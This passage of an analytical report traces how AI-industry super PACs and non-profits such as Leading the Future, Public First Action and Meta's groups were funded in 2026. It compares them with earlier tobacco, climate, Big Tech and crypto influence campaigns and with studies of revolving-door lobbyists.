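| April–June 2026 | $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission | Transferred |
| To late October 2026 | $21.3 million by Think Big and $17.4 million by American Mission, each through one company | Spent |

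The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and the second-quarter figures from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The transfers total $20 million for each of the two main affiliates. Koltai (2026) reached the same totals from FEC records in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat.

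The $5 million for Build American AI needs checking against the original filing. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that the network had raised $50.8 million and still had $49.6 million at the end of 2025. The $1.2 million difference is too small to cover a $5 million gift, unless the cash total includes the non-profit's money.

The Brockmans' donations to Leading the Future show why pledges and gifts need separate columns. The Brockmans promised the super PAC $50 million and paid half of it in 2025, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Greg Brockman then told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the other $25 million, as *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*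 (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the decision to pressure from employees. The gifts were the Brockmans' personal money, although campaigners often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC, and many of OpenAI's staff evidently didn't want the association.

The network's announced totals are also much larger than its filings show. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but the public record then showed about $75 million from the four main donors and Andreessen's firm. Koltai later put the network's funding at $125 million, citing FEC filings, but the super PACs alone can't have raised that much. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by then, and the whole network reported $34 million in cash, so at most about $86 million can have gone into the main super PAC. The other $39 million may be unpaid pledges or may have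 gone straight to the non-profit arm.

That arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future's organisers set up in late 2025 to run issue advertising for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that it had about $50 million in cash during the midterm campaign. The only gift to it on record is the $5 million from Leading the Future, so at least $45 million has no public source. Build American AI has also launched its own super PAC, Building the Future. If the non-profit funds the super PAC, the filings will name Build American AI as the donor but won't show who funded Build American AI.

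Koltai examined the last link, the advertisement, by searching Google's ad library and analysing more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. To identify the funders of the McAdams ad, a voter would have had to find the name Think Big in Google's ad library, then Leading the Future in Think Big's FEC filings, and then Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans in Leading the Future's filings.

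Some messages may not appear in an ad library. *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page by QuitGPT, which opposes the network, alleges that the network paid TikTok influencers to warn about China and funded a news site written by AI. The page links to reporting by Wired and others for these claims, and that reporting is a better starting point for anyone who wants to use them.

### The Delaware companies

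In October 2026 The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million, most of the network's spending for the year, through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered advertising, production and consulting, among other things. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises these findings. Think Big paid Lantern slightly more than the $20.5 million of income traced above, so it probably had another donor or received a later transfer.

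The super PACs' donors are public, even though the money is routed through Delaware. The two companies there conceal the firms and people who did the work. FEC filings normally show which pollsters, advertisers and consultants a super PAC hires, and so whether it shares any of them with a candidate from whom it is supposed to be independent. Here the filings list only one company for each super PAC.

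The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had already complained to the FEC on May 5. According to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), neither company appears to be a genuine commercial contractor dealing with its super PAC at arm's length. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered on the same day in 2025, that both give mail centres as their addresses, and that each had received more than 90% of its super PAC's spending. These details would fit shell companies, but they would also fit two new firms that one network set up to manage its contractors. The case depends on whether such firms count as real vendors.

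Leading the Future told Wired that its methods are legal and didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC can't settle the question for now because it has too few commissioners to act on complaints. The Intercept's reporting does not establish that anyone broke the law.

Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the large tech companies, says the parent super PAC similarly pays its communications and strategy consultants through Prusik Partners LLC.

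### Anthropic and Public First Action

Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, is a 501(c)(4) non-profit that funds three super PACs, whereas Leading the Future is a super PAC with a non-profit arm. Public First Action's three PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Anthropic is Public First Action's only large donor on the public record, and only because it chose to disclose its giving. The company announced a $20 million gift on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the gift as support for public education about AI, transparency rules and export controls, and set no public limit on how Public First Action could use it. Many news outlets assumed that it would pay for election ads. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told the AI news site Transformer that the company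 had barred any use of the money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). When the company gave another $20 million on July 21, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, so the restriction may have been a legal precaution as much as a choice. Before the disclosure, as Transformer points out, Public First Action had benefited from appearing to have Anthropic's fortune behind its candidates. The agreement isn't public, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for the restriction.

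The restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to, because money spent on other work raises the amount the group may spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its main activity, and people usually take this to mean that election work must stay under half of its total spending. Under that reading, if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Transformer warns that the true limit may be well below half, which would shrink the effect but not remove it.

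The two kinds of spending are also hard to tell apart. In one ad, Public First Action said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may count as education. In July 2026 the group started a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

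Most of Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are unknown. On June 30, 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The remaining $60 million or so may include a few million in gifts to the super PACs, whose donors are public, if the group counted those gifts in its total.

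By Koltai's count, FEC filings showed that by the start of November Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. The filings list Public First Action as the donor of all $24.3 million. If Anthropic's restriction held, none of that money came from Anthropic, and the public doesn't know who provided it.

The lag was just as bad early in the campaign. When Transformer looked in April, the three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million on elections, but their filings listed only one contribution from Public First Action, for $50,000.

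Some money from Anthropic's staff goes directly into elections under the donors' names. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million. By the start of November, the PAC had transferred $4.3 million to the other two super PACs, so adding up the receipts of all three counts that sum twice.

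Public First, then, is less open than Leading the Future about who funds its election spending. Most of the money in Leading the Future's super PACs can be traced to a handful of named people. Both networks also have a non-profit with tens of millions of dollars from anonymous donors.

Industry-wide totals don't show which donors fund which campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, and calls it an open effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' policies. The total combines money from Anthropic and Andreessen, although they fund opposing campaigns, and Anthropic says its gifts can't be used to elect anyone.

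### Meta's super PACs and the AI Infrastructure Coalition

Meta has set up super PACs that it alone funds. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta". Two smaller groups, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, get their money through the American Technology Excellence Project. All four groups work on state elections, so tracing their funding may require state election records as well as federal ones.

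The $65 million figure is out of date, though people still quote it. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that in July and August 2026 the American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million to Meta and the California group refunded $3 million. That reduced Meta's net contribution to $40 million. The company called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. Committees report refunds as spending, so a reader who looks only at donations will miss them.

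Meta names all four groups on its website and publishes its corporate contributions to such groups twice a year. Voters who see only the groups' names learn much less about who funds them.

The AI Infrastructure Coalition is closer to a trade association. It launched in November 2025 to support President Trump's AI plan and resist tighter scrutiny of the industry. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, ExxonMobil and several electricity companies, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). The former senator Kyrsten Sinema and the former congressman Garret Graves co-chair it. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) reports that the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells also backs it. The member list shows which companies the coalition represents, but not how much each one pays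 or whether, for example, Google pays more than Corning, the glass maker.

Member lists are more useful when compared. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 supporters of a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Meta is one of them, and ten others, including NetChoice, TechNet, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the Libertas Institute, appear on Meta's list of organisations that it belonged to or worked with in 2025.

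The overlap doesn't mean Meta bought ten endorsements. Meta's list gives no amounts and covers everything from membership to event support. It includes well over a hundred organisations, including digital-rights groups such as Access Now and many local chambers of commerce. But the overlap is a reason to ask each supporter how much Meta pays it, and to stop counting the 25 as independent voices until they answer.

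### Does the group speak for its funders or its members?

A clear sign that a group speaks for its funders is that its budget changes when they change their minds. The American Technology Excellence Project returned almost half of Meta's money within a year of receiving it. The group has no members to consult, so nobody else had a say. According to Quartz (2025), hired political consultants run it, led by the Republican strategist Brian Baker and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions.

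Another sign is a message that avoids the funders' interest. Koltai found ads from both AI networks that were about Trump, not AI. A group that had to persuade its members to pay for an ad would find it harder to leave out the subject they joined for.

A membership group, such as a union, has people who pay dues, can vote out its leaders and can leave. The American Infrastructure Alliance, which AI companies and unions launched in September 2026 to support data centres, therefore has partners with real members, whoever funds it. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the alliance's aim as working with governments on standards for the sites. But a construction union has its own reasons to want data centres built, and its support for them is not evidence of what its members think about safety audits.

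A trade association's members are also its funders, and it is proper for CCIA to speak for the companies that pay it. An association can be misleading when it claims to speak for start-ups or consumers. Readers can then ask how many start-ups pay dues and vote.

Agreement between a group and its donor is weak evidence of whether the donor influences the group. Public First Action's priorities match Anthropic's closely, but donors naturally pick groups that already agree with them. Dates can help rule out influence, since a gift can't have caused a position that the group took before receiving it. Open disagreement is stronger evidence of independence. Anthropic said in February that it opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. If Anthropic later endorses a federal deal that Public First Action thinks is too weak, and the group campaigns against that deal anyway, it will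 have shown that it doesn't just repeat Anthropic's positions. Leading the Future could show the same independence by backing a state safety law that Andreessen opposes.

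## Comparing AI coalitions with earlier ones

Critics of the AI industry often accuse it of repeating what tobacco and oil companies did. Many of those companies' internal papers have since become public, so historians can compare what a coalition told the public with what its funders knew. Nobody outside the AI companies can make that comparison for AI coalitions yet. Two newer campaigns are also relevant because some of today's AI donors funded them. Meta's American Edge used fear of China to oppose antitrust bills, and Leading the Future is modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake.

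### Tobacco's research bodies and front groups

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed that no company would advertise its brand as less risky than the others. The next month they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", denying there was proof of a link with lung cancer and promising more research. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for the government's later fraud case, uses the companies' own files to reconstruct what followed.

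Meanwhile, the companies' scientists were finding the opposite. In 1956 researchers at R.J. Reynolds reported "highly carcinogenic" compounds in smoke, and by 1962 they called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming". A senior Philip Morris executive said the companies should keep calling for more research because it would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The well-known line "Doubt is our product" comes from a Brown & Williamson memo written in the late 1960s.

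The companies spread that doubt through bodies they had set up together. They paid the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them in public, more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999, and their chief executives sat on its executive committee. A second body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded studies. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill of Hill & Knowlton had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* describes how company lawyers directed some of these research programmes and the companies then cited the results as disinterested. Some groups hid their link to the industry altogether. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco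 funded it. Their law firm ran it and handled the bills so that the bills wouldn't be traced to the industry.

R.J. Reynolds went further in 1994, when two federal agencies moved to regulate tobacco. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) shows how the company and a public relations firm created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back. Its first member list, in North Carolina, included tobacco growers. The 1995 national list had 39 organisations with no obvious connection to tobacco, including the US Chamber of Commerce and various taxpayer and property-rights groups. At least 18 of the 39 had taken tobacco money, and three more had grown out of groups that had.

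Reynolds, one of the country's largest cigarette makers, funded the coalition, which campaigned for less regulation of everything without drawing attention to tobacco. The coalition organised rallies in 12 states in March 1995, and Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator to speak at one without mentioning tobacco to him. The organisers claimed to be protecting small businesses, arguing that large firms "often welcome new regulations" that wipe out smaller competitors. This argument resembles Stigler's theory of regulatory capture.

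In February 1995 the House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in nearly the same words as the coalition's resolution. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence of whether anyone had copied it deliberately. They write that the coalition "appears to have been an unqualified success", but the dates don't prove that. The government did withdraw the workplace smoking rule the coalition fought, but only in December 2001, almost six years after the group last appeared in Reynolds's files.

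Hardly anyone outside the company knew about Reynolds's role at the time. Researchers could start investigating after the large tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998 and more than 40 million pages of their internal documents became public. Even then, Apollonio and Bero found only one earlier publication, from 2002, that identified the coalition as an industry front. The government also used internal documents to win its fraud case against the companies. A federal court ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years, and an appeals court unanimously upheld their liability in 2009. The 1998 settlement dissolved the Tobacco Institute and two research bodies, and the 2006 ruling barred the companies from rebuilding them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

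### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers started the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 to represent business on climate policy, and it soon became the main industry group opposing mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax returns, testimony to Congress, press reports, the association's archive and a few interviews. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. On average, utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45% of its membership. Oil and gas organisations were only 15%, though one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies.

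The coalition was cheap to run, with recorded spending of $8.3 million over its whole life. In 1994 members paid between $2,500 and $10,000 each. Leading the Future raised about three times the coalition's lifetime spending in its first five months, after adjusting for inflation.

Year after year, the coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that emission cuts would damage the economy, and that any treaty had to bind developing countries too. The first argument became untenable in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, found "a discernible human influence on global climate". That same month, in an internal memo to the coalition, its own scientists rejected virtually all the sceptics' arguments. The coalition kept making them, and joined a campaign to discredit Ben Santer, the lead author of the panel's key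 chapter. Governments endorsed the panel's report the following summer, and BP left the coalition that October.

The economic argument lasted longer. In 1989 the coalition published a study it had commissioned, which predicted that a 20% cut in emissions would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. A 1998 study put the direct cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty negotiated the year before, at $2,700 for a family of four. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists behind the coalition's studies, later said that they had intentionally left out a full account of the cost of doing nothing. Almost any rule looks too expensive if that cost isn't fully counted.

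The third argument, about unfair competition, had a true premise, since Kyoto set binding emissions cuts for rich countries and none for developing ones. Nexus Media News describes the coalition as "scapegoating China", but in Brulle's history it complained about developing countries in general. The coalition worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. A linked industry group then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

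The Clinton administration accepted the Kyoto Protocol that December but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush pulled out in March 2001. Brulle told Grist that the coalition "achieved enormous success" (*How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*). His evidence includes government talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you."

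This is good evidence that the coalition had access, but weaker evidence that it changed the outcome. Officials often flatter the people who visit them, and the 95 to 0 vote suggests that many senators needed little persuading. Brulle acknowledges that other coalitions, large companies and conservative think tanks were lobbying for the same outcome. He also couldn't establish who held power inside the coalition or whether it paid the contrarian scientists it promoted.

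### American Edge

Facebook, now Meta, founded the advocacy group American Edge, a 501(c)(4), in late 2019 with $4 million, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. Facebook confirmed in May 2020 that it was contributing to the group, but the amounts became public much later. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022) found a single $4 million donation in the group's first tax return and reasonably inferred that Facebook was the only donor. CNBC then learned from a source that the company had also given the anonymous $34 million listed in the next return, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*.

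In 2021 and 2022, American Edge opposed a set of antitrust bills, including one to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Its planned board members were Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico, Bradley Smith, a former Republican member of the Federal Election Commission, and Chris Carney, a former Democratic congressman, according to NewsBusters' *Facebook Working Behind the Scenes, Aiding Rise of Powerful Tech Lobby*, which quotes the Post. The group also worked with former national security officials.

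Much of the campaign featured people with no visible link to Facebook. Clayton Stanley, who ran an economic development organisation in Mississippi, defended the platforms in a local business paper and starred in a national advertisement about the danger to small firms. *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* describes similar articles in regional papers from California to New Hampshire. American Edge paid eight of its coalition members between $7,500 and $25,000 each in 2020, and Campaign for Accountability found that many of these groups wrote articles and papers promoting its message. The payments were small, and may have bought the groups' support or gone to groups that already agreed with American Edge.

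American Edge's other theme was China. In a January 2022 advertisement, it warned that new laws would "empower Alibaba, Tik Tok and other Chinese companies" at the expense of American ones, as Common Dreams' *Move Over Weapons Makers, Facebook's Wants Its War Profits Too* (2022) reports. The group spent more than $1.4 million on this and similar Facebook advertisements. Neither of the two main Senate antitrust bills reached a floor vote that year, but Apple, Google, Amazon and their trade groups also fought the bills, so it's hard to say how much difference Meta's money made.

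American Edge then reused the message for AI. Between February and June 2024, it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, which at least 6 million people saw. One ad called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that the ads didn't specify which laws the group opposed. American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, replied that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to overtake the United States in technology. That doesn't show that any particular AI law would help China, though it may be a reason to worry about China. Transformer also found that American Edge received $47.5 million in the 2021–22 tax year from a donor whose name isn't public.

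### Fairshake

The super PAC Fairshake worked through elections and did not need anonymous donors. Federal Election Commission filings show that it raised more than $200 million for 2024, mostly from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, spent more than $130 million on congressional races. The donors wanted lighter and clearer rules and argued that the existing ones were driving crypto jobs abroad.

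The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. In California's Senate primary, Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, over her campaign donors. In Ohio, Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno against Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. Both Porter and Brown lost. In July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first big law, the GENIUS Act, which regulates digital currencies pegged to the dollar. Brown might well have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, but spending like this is also meant to warn other politicians against opposing the industry.

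Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and its habit of running ads about subjects other than its own industry. Andreessen Horowitz has donated to both groups, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake strategist, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

### Which features AI coalitions share

| Feature | Tobacco | Global Climate Coalition | American Edge | Fairshake | AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
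| Hidden funding | Yes, including secret front groups | Members public, individual dues not | Yes | No | Documented for non-profits on both sides |
| Disputed science | Yes, against the companies' own research | Yes, against its own scientists' memo | Not a main method | No | Undisclosed ties documented; knowing denial only alleged |
| Economic-loss claims | Secondary | Central | Central | Yes | Documented |
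| Borrowed credibility | Scientists, free-market groups | Economists, contrarian scientists | Small businesses, former officials | Little | Documented, mostly in the open |
| Election threats | Mainly campaign contributions | None on record | None on record | Central | Documented |

The election threat is the easiest of these to document, because Leading the Future made it publicly. In November 2025 it announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

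Hidden funding is also documented in both AI and earlier coalitions, but what they hid differs greatly. Build American AI and Public First Action keep most of their donors anonymous, as the law allows, but neither hides which campaign it belongs to. Reynolds concealed that a tobacco company was involved at all. QuitGPT alleges that Leading the Future secretly paid influencers and funded a news site, which would be the closest AI equivalent if true.

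AI coalitions mostly borrow credibility openly, the AI Infrastructure Coalition from former members of Congress and the American Infrastructure Alliance from unions. A group that took a company's money and then presented itself as independent would be closer to the tobacco case. The overlap between Meta's list and Senator Cruz's supporters raises the suspicion that some groups have done this, but nobody has yet confirmed it.

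Trade groups publish their economic-loss claims themselves, so the source is already known. The climate case suggests checking whether a figure such as CCIA's $600 billion counts the harm that rules might prevent as well as what they might cost.

The evidence on science is the most mixed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. They found that five of the 17 had links, which the article didn't disclose, to companies that such rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded firms such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them.

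This is a clear failure of disclosure. A legislative aide reading the article would have taken it for the view of university researchers with nothing at stake. But the lack of disclosure doesn't show that the five wrote what their companies wanted. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, later helped lead the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. That group recommended transparency and incident reporting of the kind SB 53 went on to require.

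Industry ties are also so common in the field that they are weak evidence about any one person. *The Grey Hoodie Project* by Abdalla and Abdalla, which Casper and colleagues cite, compared how large tobacco and technology companies fund research. It found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it studied had at some time worked for a big technology company or taken its money. Researchers who favour safety rules should also disclose their funding, since many hold grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

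### Where AI differs

Unlike cigarette companies, which publicly denied the dangers their own scientists had reported to them, several AI companies have openly acknowledged that their products could be dangerous. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A public warning doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The cigarette makers' Frank Statement called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document from Britain which shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes didn't work and promoted them partly to keep binding rules away. AI companies have also made voluntary promises, and a fair test is whether they support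 laws that would hold them to those promises. Anthropic did well on that test in California, as did OpenAI in Illinois.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly played down the dangers. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm, has argued that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of ordinary computing. He may be wrong, but an investor who lobbies against regulating a risk he doubts isn't doing what Reynolds did in 1962.

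The AI industry also pays for both sides of the argument, and no tobacco or oil company did anything comparable in the early years. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee insisted on a "united front". Both industries later split. BP left the climate coalition, and in the 2000s Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes while Reynolds and Lorillard complained that the law would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Anthropic's critics make the same complaint about its support for safety rules. The tobacco precedent shows that a split in an industry can be a fight over market share as well as principle, but it doesn't settle who is right about Anthropic.

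The biggest difference is probably the evidence. By the early 1960s researchers could count deaths from lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers. The catastrophes that AI safety rules are meant to prevent haven't happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate it. Models have become far more capable since then, but the largest risks are still forecasts.

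Casper and colleagues accept the uncertainty but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to keep records, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they argue that it is a poor reason to delay a reporting requirement, because the reports would give governments better evidence. A clean safety record doesn't reassure them much either. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

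This is persuasive for most of what SB 53 requires, but less so for audits. Casper and colleagues call the downside of the simplest process rules "practically negligible", but they mean rules such as registering a large model with the government. An independent audit of a whole safety programme is much more demanding.

### The quarrel over the tobacco comparison

Comparing someone with a tobacco company suggests that they know their product kills people and are lying about it. Critics of the comparison object that people who make it assume bad faith without proving it. A person can ask for more evidence about AI because the evidence is thin, and the comparison makes them sound as if they were being paid to lie.

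Casper and colleagues partly invite this objection by asking readers to guess which of three quotations came from the tobacco and climate fights and which from the debate over SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but a request for reasonable proof sounds the same whether the sceptic is honest or not. The tobacco companies' requests were dishonest because the companies already had the proof in their files, and a quotation can't show whether a speaker has such proof.

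They answer that their argument doesn't depend on motive. They describe the people who call for evidence-based AI policy as a diverse group who often disagree, and warn against taking a "one-dimensional view" of them. They object that a high standard of proof delays rules whatever the intentions of the person who proposes it, and that companies with money at stake have good reason to amplify such proposals. They quote S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". His "always" goes too far, because the evidence sometimes arrives quickly and sometimes shows that there was no danger.

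Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison, which is about how funding affects a research field, assumes even less bad faith. A company can fund academics who are already inclined to agree with it, and their work then gets more attention than it otherwise would. Every researcher involved may be sincere, which is also why journals require disclosure from everyone instead of trying to judge who is honest.

The reply supports the modest version of the comparison, that AI companies use some of the tobacco companies' methods and that these methods can delay good rules. It doesn't support the accusation that AI companies are lying about known harms. The appeals court that upheld the tobacco ruling found the companies' statements fraudulent because the companies "knew of their falsity at the time", and distinguished those statements from "sincere attempts to persuade". To support the accusation of lying,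 a critic would need the same kind of evidence about an AI company, such as an internal finding that a model was dangerous and a later public statement denying it.

The lack of such a document doesn't clear the AI companies. The cigarette makers' files took more than 40 years to come out. Casper and colleagues also point to legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because the record could be used against a company in court. A company that follows this advice may leave nothing for later researchers to find, which is one reason they want the law to require developers to document their risks.

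## What studies show about hiring former officials

Former officials appear in several of these campaigns, including American Edge and the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Companies also hire many former officials for less public work, as lobbyists, lawyers and executives.

Researchers offer two explanations for why companies hire former officials. The access explanation is that a company pays for the people a former official knows and can reach. The expertise explanation is that it pays for the official's knowledge of a technical subject or of how a committee or agency works. Expertise may just help a company comply and argue better, while access gets it a hearing that others don't get.

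Lobbyists tend to prefer the expertise explanation. The two explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers can check against public records.

| Situation | If companies pay for access | If companies pay for expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist's former boss leaves office | The lobbyist's revenue falls at once | Little changes, because the lobbyist still has the knowledge |
| A friendly politician moves to a committee on another subject | The lobbyist takes up the new subject | The lobbyist keeps the old subject and finds other politicians |
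| An official hopes for a job in industry | The official goes easy on possible employers | The official works harder or enforces more strictly, to show skill |

### When a senator leaves office

Lobbyists who used to work in Congress bring in more money than other lobbyists, but that could be because Congress hires able people. To account for this, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, followed the same lobbyists over time and found that those who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

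The data covered 1,113 former congressional staff who worked at lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. During those years, 88 of them saw a senator they had worked for leave Congress, and 145 saw a House member leave. When a senator leaves, a former aide still knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure and loses only the link to a serving senator. A sudden fall in the aide's revenue at that point therefore suggests that losing the link caused it.

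The model resembles the one Draca later used to look for unregistered lobbyists, with a person in place of a firm:

ln(revenue) = lobbyist effect + β × (former bosses still in Congress) + experience + period effect + error

The lobbyist effect controls for fixed differences in talent or education between lobbyists. The period effect varies by party and chamber, so Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared a lobbyist whose Republican senator left office with others whose Republican senators stayed. Without that comparison, a bad year for everyone with Republican contacts could be mistaken for the effect of one senator's departure.

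Lobbyists' revenue dropped in the half-year after the senator they had worked for left office, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. It had not been declining beforehand. The loss depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, but had no measurable loss when the senator had sat on neither. For those who had worked for House members, the loss was about 10% and only marginally significant. A lobbyist's own ability wouldn't change with the committee a former boss sat on, so this pattern is hard to explain unless clients were paying for access to the senator.

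A former aide whose contracts bring in $760,000 a year, the median in the data, would earn about 24% less, or $182,000 a year, after losing the senator. At the average of $1.55 million, which a few very large practices pull up, the loss would be about $372,000. The 24% is an approximation. A drop of 0.24 in the logarithm of revenue multiplies revenue by e^−0.24, or 0.787, which is a fall of 21%, or about $162,000 for the median lobbyist.

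These sums refer to the value of lobbying contracts, not to the lobbyist's pay. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues credited the full value of each contract to every lobbyist who worked on it, so four people sharing a $40,000 contract each have $40,000 in the data. Adding up the losses of lobbyists who worked together would count the same money more than once.

The design separates a former aide's connection to a senator from general knowledge, but that connection can include knowledge about the senator. A former aide knows which arguments persuade the senator and which issues matter in the senator's home state, and that knowledge also loses its value when the senator retires. The 24% therefore doesn't necessarily measure the value of favours.

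Clients pay lobbyists for what they expect to get, so the amount they pay doesn't show whether policy changed. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients get a return. A company could spend $182,000 on a well-connected lobbyist and get a meeting but no change to the bill.

### Following people or subjects

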